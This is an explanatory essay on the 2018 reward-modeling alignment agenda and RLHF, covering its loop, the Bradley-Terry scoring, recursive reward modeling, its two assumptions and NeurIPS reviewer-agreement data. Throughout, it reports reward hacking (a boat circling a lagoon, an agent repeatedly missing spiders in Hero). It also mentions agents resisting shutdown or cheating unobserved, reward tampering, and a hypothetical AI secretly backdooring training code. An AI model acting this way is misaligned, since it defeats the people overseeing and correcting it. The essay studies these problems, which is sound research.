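# The 2018 reward-modeling agenda: its design and its two core assumptions

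## How the 2018 proposal works

Reward modeling is a method for training AI agents on tasks whose goal nobody can write as a formula. A person judges samples of the agent's behavior, a neural network learns to predict those judgments, and the agent learns to behave in ways the network scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and four colleagues at DeepMind, proposed the method as a general approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Prototypes already existed for video games and simulated robots. Developers later applied the method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

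### Why real tasks lack a reward function

The proposal uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. An agent is a system that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called the reward at every step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. The agent learns by trying actions rather than by being shown what to do, and actions that tend to precede high reward become more frequent.

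Games suit this kind of training because they have a built-in reward, such as the score in an Atari game or a win in Go. Ordering food, answering email, writing software and running a business have no such built-in reward. The user of an email assistant can recognize a good reply but could not state a rule that separates good replies from bad ones in every case.

An approximate rule can reward behavior the user doesn't want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function will often lead to behavior that scores well but leaves the user dissatisfied. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described a real case from a boat-racing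 game that awards points for passing over buoys along the track. An agent that OpenAI had trained to collect points found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing, and it circled there without finishing the race.

Agents can also surprise their designers in useful ways. Leike compared the boat with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have chosen the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. The boat also did something a person would not have done, but its points were a poor substitute for completing the course, while AlphaGo's reward matched the goal of winning. An agent that is free to find a move like this therefore needs an accurate statement of the goal, which does not exist for most useful work.

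### The problem and three requirements

Leike and colleagues pose the agent alignment problem as the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" The setting is the same as above, except that the user communicates with the agent through some channel instead of a reward. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave this channel unspecified, so it could carry demonstrations, scores, comparisons or an explicit objective. A solution is a policy whose behavior matches what the user intends, so two users with different intentions can require different policies in the same environment.

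The problem covers one agent and one user. Leike explained why in the comments under *New safety research agenda* (2018), Vika's post announcing the paper on the online forum LessWrong. His team thought that aligning a single agent to a single user was the hardest technical part of the alignment problem, and chose to focus on it.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" calls for a solution that is scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable technique keeps working on agents that outperform people across a wide variety of domains. One that fails as agents improve can only be a stopgap. The solution must be economical because developers have a reason to build an unaligned agent if an aligned one costs more or performs worse. "Pragmatic" means aiming for a minimal product that achieves alignment in practice, without expecting to solve every safety problem. The paper compares this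 to physicists knowing enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. It describes complete trust in a system as impossible and aims for enough trust to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

### Once round the loop

The proposal trains two components. The reward model is a network that scores behavior by how well it matches what the user wants. The policy learns to raise that score through reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues call the reward model's task learning the "What?" and the policy's task learning the "How?".

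For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, even though nobody knew how to write a reward function for it.

1. The robot moves about under its current policy, which at the start is random, and the software stores the trajectories.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks the clip that comes closer to a backflip, or marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them.
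3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, learning to give higher scores to the kind of clip that the person prefers.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores. The robot begins to move differently, and its new movements supply the next clips.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

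The numbered steps overlap in time. In the 2017 system, the acting, the judging and the fitting of the reward model ran side by side, each passing its latest results to the next. Leike and colleagues keep this overlap in their general design, training the reward model and the policy concurrently with the user in the loop throughout. An untrained reward model gives meaningless scores and could push the policy into behavior that later training never corrects. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on a first batch of comparisons before the policy began to learn. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

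In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead began by training the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player, so that the earliest clips already contained something worth judging. A full run used 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more during training.

### From comparisons to scores

The agenda leaves the form of feedback open. This section takes pairwise comparison as its example because the prototypes used it and it became the usual choice for language models. Christiano and colleagues preferred it to numerical ratings because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

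A comparison says only which of two items is better, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. Let r(a) and r(b) be the scores that the reward model gives to items a and b. The predicted probability that the user prefers a is then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the further a's score rises above b's, the closer the probability comes to 1. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

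Training compares these predictions with what the user actually chose. For each pair, training tries to minimize the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the user's choice. Suppose a scores 2.0 and b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts with probability 0.82 that the user prefers a. If the user prefers a, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training raises a's score and lowers b's only a little. If the user prefers b, to which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about four and a half times as strongly.

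When the items are clips, r(a) is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each step in the clip. The user judges a second or two of movement as a whole, and the model learns from many comparisons how much reward to assign to each step. The policy then receives a reward at every step.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave all predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't fix a natural scale, but reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the reward model's output every 100,000 steps. The formula also implies that a person almost never prefers an item that scores ten points lower, so one careless click on such a pair produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Every choice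 then has a probability of at least 0.05, and no single click can produce a loss above 3.0.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents the Bradley-Terry reward model as the canonical one, and describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences. When the formula is applied to language models, the policy is the model that writes the answers, a and b are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model usually gives each whole answer a single score.

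### What the separation is meant to buy

A simpler design would train the policy directly on the user's reactions. Leike and colleagues give four reasons for placing a reward model between the user and the policy. Later critics have disputed whether the benefits of this separation outweigh its drawbacks.

One reason to train a reward model is that it reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Reinforcement learning can take weeks of playing time to master an Atari game, and no one can react to all of it. A reward model can, after learning from human feedback on a sample. In a full run by Ibarz and colleagues, the agent took 50 million steps. The 6,800 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, covered at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of the total. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand. They also estimated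 that an Atari run with about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in labor at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, so further savings on labels would not have changed the total much. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

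The second reason concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to an outcome. A Go player who wins after two hundred moves does not automatically know which moves won the game. A user who teaches by demonstration, or by approving individual actions, has to know roughly what the best actions are, and the agent will rarely do much better than its teacher. When the user judges only outcomes, the agent has to find the actions itself. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike again used the example of a backflip, which he could recognize on video without being able to do one.

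The agent still has to find good behavior before anyone can approve of it, which can be difficult. In two Atari games that require long exploration, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from comparisons alone. With expert demonstrations, the agent made progress in both games. The annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they tended to favor clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These preferences produced reward models that trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behavior.

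Because the reward model and the policy are separate, each can also be checked separately. When an agent trained this way performs badly, the reward model may have learned the wrong goal, or the policy may have failed to pursue the right one. Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four possible causes: a reward model that does not fit its data, a policy that does not maximize the learned reward, mistaken labels, and a user who judges success differently from the game's scoring. They could tell these apart because Atari games have a true score, which they hid from the agent and then compared with the learned reward. In most games, a reward model trained on simulated, error-free comparisons tracked the true score reasonably well, which ruled out the first cause. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model failed only when trained on human comparisons, partly because the annotators penalized the character's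 death and the game's score does not.

Real tasks have no hidden score, so the nearest substitute is to test the reward model on user judgments left out of its training data. Comparing only average scores in such a test can be misleading. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models against learned reward models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Over several rounds of training, the average scores of the learned model and the larger model drew closer together, but the full distributions of their scores still diverged once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

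The last advantage is that a better agent can be used in the same setup. Reinforcement learning algorithms were improving quickly in 2018, and the proposal was meant to let alignment work benefit from that progress without starting over. Some evidence suggested this would work. The 2017 system had used algorithms that adjust the policy directly, and Ibarz and colleagues replaced them with one that estimates the value of each action. Learning from comparisons worked about as well overall, although results in individual games changed. Wolf and colleagues used a third kind of algorithm, proximal policy optimization, a common choice for language models.

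### Why the feedback has to stay online

Finishing the reward model before training the agent worked badly in the early experiments, though it would be cheaper because annotators would not be needed during the agent's training.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same moves. The early clips showed poor play, so the reward model learned only part of what matters in the game. As the policy changed, it reached situations that no comparison had covered.

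Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward kept climbing while the actual score collapsed.

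Leike explained that in Hero, a game that gives points for shooting spiders, the agent stood close to a spider, began to fire, and turned away so that the shot missed. The frozen reward model had learned to reward the moment just before a hit, and since the spider survived, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking. When a person is still giving feedback, the trick appears in the clips as soon as it becomes common, the person marks it as bad, and the next update of the reward model removes the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Even with live feedback, performance sometimes dipped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

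Evidence from language models supports the advice and qualifies it. The basic form of RLHF collects comparisons once and then trains the policy on a fixed reward model, the arrangement that failed in Atari. Wolf and colleagues compared it with a version in which each round collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model, and trains a policy again. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. After a single round, the stand-in for human judges gave negative scores to policies that had moved far enough. This is overoptimization, training past the point where a higher score from the reward model still means better behavior. By the fourth round, policies kept positive scores even at large distances. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all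 rounds together worked best.

However, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. A policy that continued from the previous round's overoptimized version failed to recover even with a refreshed reward model, while one that restarted from the original model did well. In these small language models, with a simulated judge, correction repaired the reward model more reliably than it repaired the policy, whereas the Atari result had suggested that a correction from the user is enough to undo an exploit.

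More recent work has returned to training the reward model and the policy together. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes this as a general shift, motivated by the view that a fixed reward model makes reward hacking worse. Its method improves the reward model with the policy's latest answers at every training step. Unlike the 2018 design, it does not need a person to look at those answers, because the reward model's own scores sort them into good and bad examples.

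Online feedback responds to what the agent has already done, so it cannot prevent outcomes that should not happen even once. Leike and colleagues give the examples of emails that an assistant should never write and a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients. For such cases, they suggest feedback on hypothetical situations and hard constraints that block an action outright. Another danger is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the code or memory that holds its reward. A more accurate reward model does not prevent this, but more secure software and hardware might. Finally, an agent with a perfect reward model can still behave badly because it explored too little or its training stalled, a problem they call the reward-result gap.

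### When the user cannot judge the outcome

Reward modeling requires a user who can tell good behavior from bad, and an unaided person often cannot do this for a chip design or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. The 2018 proposal addresses this with recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained by reward modeling help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. In an example Leike gave to the Future of Life Institute, the main agent produces a chip layout too complicated for any expert to follow. The user knows which properties matter, such as speed and heat, and trains a helper agent to report on each of them. The user then uses the reports to give feedback on the layout. If a heat report is too hard to check, the user breaks that evaluation down in the same way, until a person can directly judge every task at the lowest level. Training starts with those tasks and proceeds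 upward. For this to work, each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The breakdown also has to be complete, because the main agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. A helper with small flaws also gives a slightly wrong training signal to the agent above it, and Leike and his coauthors did not know whether such flaws would grow or fade from level to level. In December 2019 Leike described the scheme as "only in the idea stage".

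In the LessWrong thread under Vika's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked how the agenda differed from the work of Paul Christiano, who had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". Christiano answered that recursive reward modeling fits his own framework, iterated amplification, in which a system's current abilities help train its more capable successor. But he said that, as he understood it, the DeepMind team had reached the idea mostly independently.

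### The two assumptions and what the paper sets aside

Leike and colleagues base the research direction on two assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy."

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives no number for what counts as "sufficiently" accurate. The learned reward should be accurate enough to avoid, in practice, specification problems, in which the agent's incentives differ from the objectives the user meant it to have. For example, an agent might have an incentive to prevent people from switching it off, cause irreversible side effects, cheat when no one is watching, or escape the limits on where it may operate. The hope is to remove all these problems at once by teaching the reward model that users do not want such things. The paper assumes that a model with enough capacity and the right training algorithm can extract the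 user's intentions from data. Machine learning systems of the time were easy to fool with specially crafted inputs and did poorly on unfamiliar ones, which the paper treats as relevant to the assumption but not as contradicting it. Because the assumption depends on capacity and training, one faulty reward model does not refute it, but failures that persisted as models, data and training methods improved would count heavily against it.

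The second assumption in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is that "for many tasks we want to solve, evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing ..." "Easier" can mean less labor, less effort or fewer insights. The paper also allows a reading by analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Evaluation can be easier in one sense but not another. For example, checking a long contract for a hidden flaw may take less time than drafting it but just as much expertise. The paper notes one exception to the assumption, which is that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it. According to the paper, evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

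The first assumption is about what a model can learn from feedback, and the second is about whether the user can give good feedback. Neither implies the other. For example, a reward model could reproduce a user's judgments perfectly on a task the user judges badly.

The paper presents a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales. It warns against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

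The 2018 paper also leaves out what it calls the preference payload: whose preferences the agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. It describes these questions as important but argues that the method doesn't depend on the answers, since it would work with any user's preferences or any ethical view given enough feedback. Developers soon had to choose answers in practice, because they replaced the paper's single user with large groups of paid raters and, later, with other models.

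Wei Dai raised another omission in the same thread. People judge reliably only within a familiar range of situations, and a capable agent could change its user's surroundings so much that the user faces situations outside that range. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's scope. Dai objected to excluding it, arguing that if a user's judgments stop making sense in some situations, it is hard even to define what being aligned with that user means.

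## The authors' case for the two assumptions

In 2018 Leike and colleagues supported their two assumptions mainly with everyday intuitions and an analogy from theoretical computer science. Leike extended the case in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. By then he worked at OpenAI and had seen RLHF succeed on language models.

### Learning what someone wants

Most people can learn what others want, and Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is not too hard for a machine. The task involves concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a reply rude or a room tidy. Machine learning had already been used to learn concepts of this kind. No one can write down a rule that separates pictures of cats from dogs, but a network can learn the difference from enough labeled photographs. The same approach might work for the concepts involved in a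 user's intentions. If some intentions have no short formal statement, learning them may be the only way to specify them.

Reward modeling is more demanding than classifying photographs, because training then pushes a policy toward whatever the network scores highly. Leike wrote in 2022 that learning human values should not, in theory, differ fundamentally from learning to recognize a cat, but that it was unclear whether training an agent to pursue such a fuzzy goal would work in practice. When he began working on learning from human preferences, he thought it reasonably likely to fail. He regarded OpenAI's later experiments on summarizing text as the first convincing demonstration that a language model could be trained toward a fuzzy, somewhat ambiguous goal.

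### An existence proof

Leike and colleagues defend their hope of removing all specification problems at once with a short argument that a suitable reward function exists.

Let H be the set of histories, meaning full trajectories, in which the agent behaves acceptably and so avoids all these problems. Define a reward that checks the agent every few steps and gives it one point if its history so far belongs to H, and zero otherwise. The agent collects every point if it stays in H, but gets none after it leaves, for example by disabling its off switch. A policy with any chance of leaving H therefore earns less on average than one that never leaves, so every optimal policy for this reward behaves acceptably with probability 1.

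Leike and colleagues assume only that H is not empty. In a world with chance events, the argument requires the slightly stronger assumption that some policy can stay within H whatever happens. If a power failure could make a robot drop a heavy load on someone no matter how carefully it moved, no reward function would bring the probability of acceptable behavior to 1.

The proof answers the objection that no reward function could express what users want. It doesn't help find one, because computing this reward requires deciding whether a given history belongs to H, and that takes the knowledge the reward model is supposed to acquire. Leike and colleagues list what remains open. The reward model needs enough capacity to represent the function, and it has to learn the function from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly to unlabeled histories. The trained agent also has to end up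 close enough to H, since real training seldom finds an optimal policy.

With unlimited data from the right distribution, even a lookup table could serve as the reward model. The practical question is how accurate the model can be on a realistic labeling budget. Leike and colleagues suggested getting more from that budget by using existing films and prose, which contain a great deal of information about human intentions. They estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of film, would cost around $50 million. The estimate assumed ten hours of work for each hour of film, at $10 per hour of work.

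### What language models already know

In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues also suggested that alignment might get easier as agents become more capable. An agent that can do many kinds of real-world work may have had to learn about cooperation, fairness and what other people are thinking. Feedback would then only need to point to concepts the agent already has, which should take much less data than teaching them from nothing. As a reason for doubt, they noted that specially crafted inputs could fool the networks of the time. This suggests that a network may generalize in ways that people don't, and more labels alone may not fix the problem.

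By 2022 Leike thought events had favored the hopeful possibility. A few years earlier, training agents from scratch in games and simulated worlds had seemed the likely route to advanced AI. Such agents would have known little about human society, so their designers would have had to teach them how people think and what people care about. Leike wrote that language models "come preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", including detailed knowledge of human preferences and values. They also did not start out as agents pursuing their own goals, and further training easily changed their behavior. One of his examples was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose behavior improved greatly after training on only about 50,000 human comparisons.

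This is a good argument that the first assumption requires less feedback than it seemed to in 2018. But a model that knows what people value has also learned related concepts, such as what people approve of, what they find convincing and what they say in public. Feedback still has to select the right concept, which can be hard when they agree on most examples. Leike himself warned against reading too much into the early results, which were achieved "on easy mode" because the systems were not yet smarter than people, and said the approach could still fail on systems that were.

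### Finding a solution and checking one

The second assumption has a counterpart in computational complexity theory. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the analogy in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Leike and colleagues adopted the analogy a few months later.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any algorithm can find one that quickly. In the analogy, the user acts as the checking algorithm. An agent that copies the user's answers can learn only tasks analogous to problems in P, but an agent that searches for answers and has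 the user check them can also learn tasks analogous to problems in NP, including ones whose solutions the user could not have found.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines joining some of them, called edges. The task is to find a round trip along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once. For example, a graph might have five vertices, A to E, and the six edges AB, AC, AD, BD, BE and CE.

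Suppose someone proposes the route A, C, E, B, D and back to A. Checking it takes ten steps, five to confirm that each vertex appears once and five to confirm that the graph contains the edges AC, CE, EB, BD and DA. The graph contains all five edges, so the route is a solution.

A naive search for the route starts at A and tries the other four vertices in every order, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possibilities. Every round trip appears twice, once in each direction, so there are 12 different trips. Only one of them works in this graph, and in a graph with no solution the search would have to reject all 12. With 20 vertices, checking a route takes 40 steps, while the number of different trips is about 60 million billion. Better algorithms avoid most of this work, but nobody knows one that solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm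 for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

Leike and colleagues cite the widespread belief that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check. The question was still open in early December 2026, and most computer scientists still held that belief, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026). By then, AI had refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a method whose running time grows more slowly than that, and OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis. Neither result put 3-SAT in P. They also have no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts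 to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. A proof of a related algebraic conjecture then raised it to 96.

Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we would learn little about any particular job, because the classes describe the hardest cases as inputs grow without limit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs do very well on the cases people care about. Finding solutions would then be easy in practice too, and the advantage of checking would shrink. Human users, unlike checking algorithms, also get tired and miss steps. Irving and colleagues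 describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only". The analogy makes it plausible that checking is often much easier than finding, but whether this holds for writing software or running a business is an empirical question.

### Yes-or-no questions

The same graph shows why Leike and colleagues made an exception for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the user asks only whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, and the agent answers "yes". There are only two possible answers, so checking this one means solving the problem, and the user has to do the same search as the agent.

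Their remedy, an explanation alongside the answer, is in this case the cycle itself, which the user can check in ten steps.

The remedy works less well when the answer is "no". Some graphs allow a short explanation. For example, a vertex with only one edge rules out a cycle that visits every vertex, because the traveler would have to leave by the same edge used to arrive. But no known kind of short, easily checked explanation exists for every graph without such a cycle. A second agent that tries hard to find a cycle would help the user. If a capable searcher finds none, the user has some reason to believe the "no".

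### Recursion as alternating quantifiers

Recursive reward modeling uses a second agent in a similar way, and Leike and colleagues describe it in logical notation. The formula ∃x φ(x) means "there is an x for which φ is true". In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior x and the user evaluates whether φ(x) is true, meaning that the behavior is good.

Adding a helper gives the formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". For example, x could be the design of a bridge, y an engineer's objection to it, and φ(x, y) the statement that the design survives the objection. The main agent proposes x, the helper responds with y, and the user considers y when judging x. If the helper always finds a fatal objection when there is one, a design that survives its response survives every possible objection. If the helper sometimes misses fatal objections,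 surviving its response doesn't show that the formula is true.

Each further helper adds another quantifier. Almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and Leike and colleagues took this as a hint that recursion could cover a very general range of tasks. A helper can respond with an objection or with a report on one aspect of the work, such as a heat report on a chip layout or, in an example from the 2018 paper, a plot summary of a fantasy novel that an agent has written.

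Irving and colleagues worked out how far alternating arguments can extend what a limited judge can decide. If the number of rounds in a debate may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In one of their examples, an agent, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers, and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about 20 divisions, the two agents disagree over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

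More recent theory suggests that the judge needs to do even less work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's effort by the number of bits of a debate that the judge has to inspect. They proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the input size, so doubling the input adds a roughly constant amount of reading. This result and the earlier one show that limited human attention is not a barrier in principle, but both assume that the debaters play optimally and the judge applies the rules without error. Only experiments can settle whether trained agents and real people come close to these conditions.

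### Games, products and jobs

In his 2022 essay, Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including ones with no formal definition of success. He had alignment research particularly in mind, because OpenAI hoped to build an AI system that would do this research while people focused on evaluating its output.

Jan Leike's first informal examples of tasks that are easier to evaluate than to perform are sports and games. Ordinary spectators would lose interest in a game if they couldn't see who was ahead or recognize a brilliant move, and the best players wouldn't stand out if the game were easy to play well. A viewer can follow a StarCraft match by comparing the two players' armies and economies without being able to manage either. The example is sound, but it comes from a biased sample. People choose to watch games that are easy to judge and hard to play, so games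 are weak evidence about tasks that nobody selected for being easy to judge.

Consumer products are usually easier to evaluate than to make. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and buyers can judge vague qualities, such as how a phone feels in the hand, as well as measurable ones. Leike gives nutritional supplements as an exception. Many lack the benefits or the dose of active ingredients that their makers claim, and some contain harmful contaminants. Detecting these problems takes expensive laboratory equipment, while buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. Where regulation is also weak, low-quality products often flood the market. Evaluating a supplement may still be easier than developing a good one, but buyers cannot do it themselves. A reward model trained on their ratings would have the same weakness, however accurately it predicted those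 ratings.

Leike draws an economic argument from employment. A company cannot afford to spend as much effort judging an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If these lower-effort judgments carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random, and companies that skipped performance reviews should outcompete those that paid for them. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had similarly compared recursive reward modeling to a company in which each manager evaluates only their direct reports. The employment argument supports the view that evaluation has some value even when it takes less effort than the work itself, but it does not establish how much, and Leike did not claim that companies get a perfect signal.

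### What two review committees agree on

Scientific peer review is the only case for which Leike gives numbers. The 2018 paper had already cited it as a reason to think that people could supervise an AI researcher, since writing an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but networks of reviewers routinely assess the results. In 2022, Leike estimated that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet in an experiment at the conference, two independent committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper, a rate he called incredibly high.

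The figure comes from the 2021 conference, where Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues sent 882 randomly chosen submissions to two committees each, without telling the committees (*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, 2021). *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reports the results of a smaller version that the conference ran in 2014.

Because both committees reject most papers, they would often agree even if they decided at random. If each accepts a paper with probability a, both accept it with probability a² and both reject it with probability (1 − a)², so they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². At an acceptance rate of 25 percent, this is 0.0625 + 0.5625, or 62.5 percent. The acceptance rate for the duplicated papers in 2021 was 22.7 percent, which gives 64.9 percent.

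| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accept | 22 | 99 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 43 | 203 |
| Both reject | 101 | 580 |
| Observed agreement | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Share of the possible improvement over chance | 31% | 35% |

The two committees agreed on 77 percent of papers in 2021, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65 percent. They therefore achieved 12 of the 35 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, or roughly a third. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that the first committee rejected. If the conference had run its reviews again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed.

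Leike also cites 94 percent agreement on which papers deserved a talk or a spotlight, the conference's highest distinctions. Chance accounts for almost all of this agreement. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Each committee passed over about 97 percent of the submissions, so two committees choosing the same numbers of papers at random would also have agreed about 94 percent of the time.

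His comparison with OpenAI's paid raters also needs to be corrected for chance agreement. He notes that the raters agreed with one another 70 to 80 percent of the time, which makes the reviewers seem about as consistent or better. But if the raters were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed half the time by choosing at random. Their agreement was then 40 to 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect, which is higher than the reviewers' on the same scale.

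The committees' decisions still carry a useful signal. In 2021 the two committees agreed on accepting 99 papers, when random decisions would have produced about 46 such agreements. Reviewing took roughly one eightieth of the effort that Leike estimates for writing a paper. Some of the disagreement was mild. The rate of inconsistent decisions fell from 23 to 16 percent when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting cases in which a committee had marked its decision as borderline. A reward model can learn from judgments this noisy if there are enough of them and the errors are random.

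Systematic errors are more worrying, and agreement rates cannot reveal them, because two committees that miss the same fault can still agree. In some of the split decisions, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Some papers presumably had faults that neither noticed. Leike therefore says only that evaluation is easier at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is not the same as advancing knowledge.

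He concedes that none of these examples proves the principle for alignment research, but argues that human researchers depend on it too. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer of advanced AI would have to find a solution independently. This makes the assumption hard to avoid for anyone who expects alignment research to succeed, though it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

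### The exceptions Leike grants

Leike lists exceptions to the principle, tasks that are easier to do than to evaluate. Writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, and cryptography relies on this difficulty. When he gave the same examples in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, yet anyone can verify them. Leike agreed. He thought the important question was whether the exceptions include the tasks people want AI to do, and he maintained that academic research, including alignment research, is not an exception.

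Another exception is work designed to deceive the evaluator. Go programs that play better than any human have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, so strong performance in ordinary play does not guarantee good judgment against an adversary. Leike gives a hypothetical case from alignment research in which a malicious AI system writes training code that secretly manipulates the random numbers used in training. Controlling those numbers alone is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would miss it. Leike thinks evaluating such work might still be easier than producing it, but much harder than evaluating honest work.

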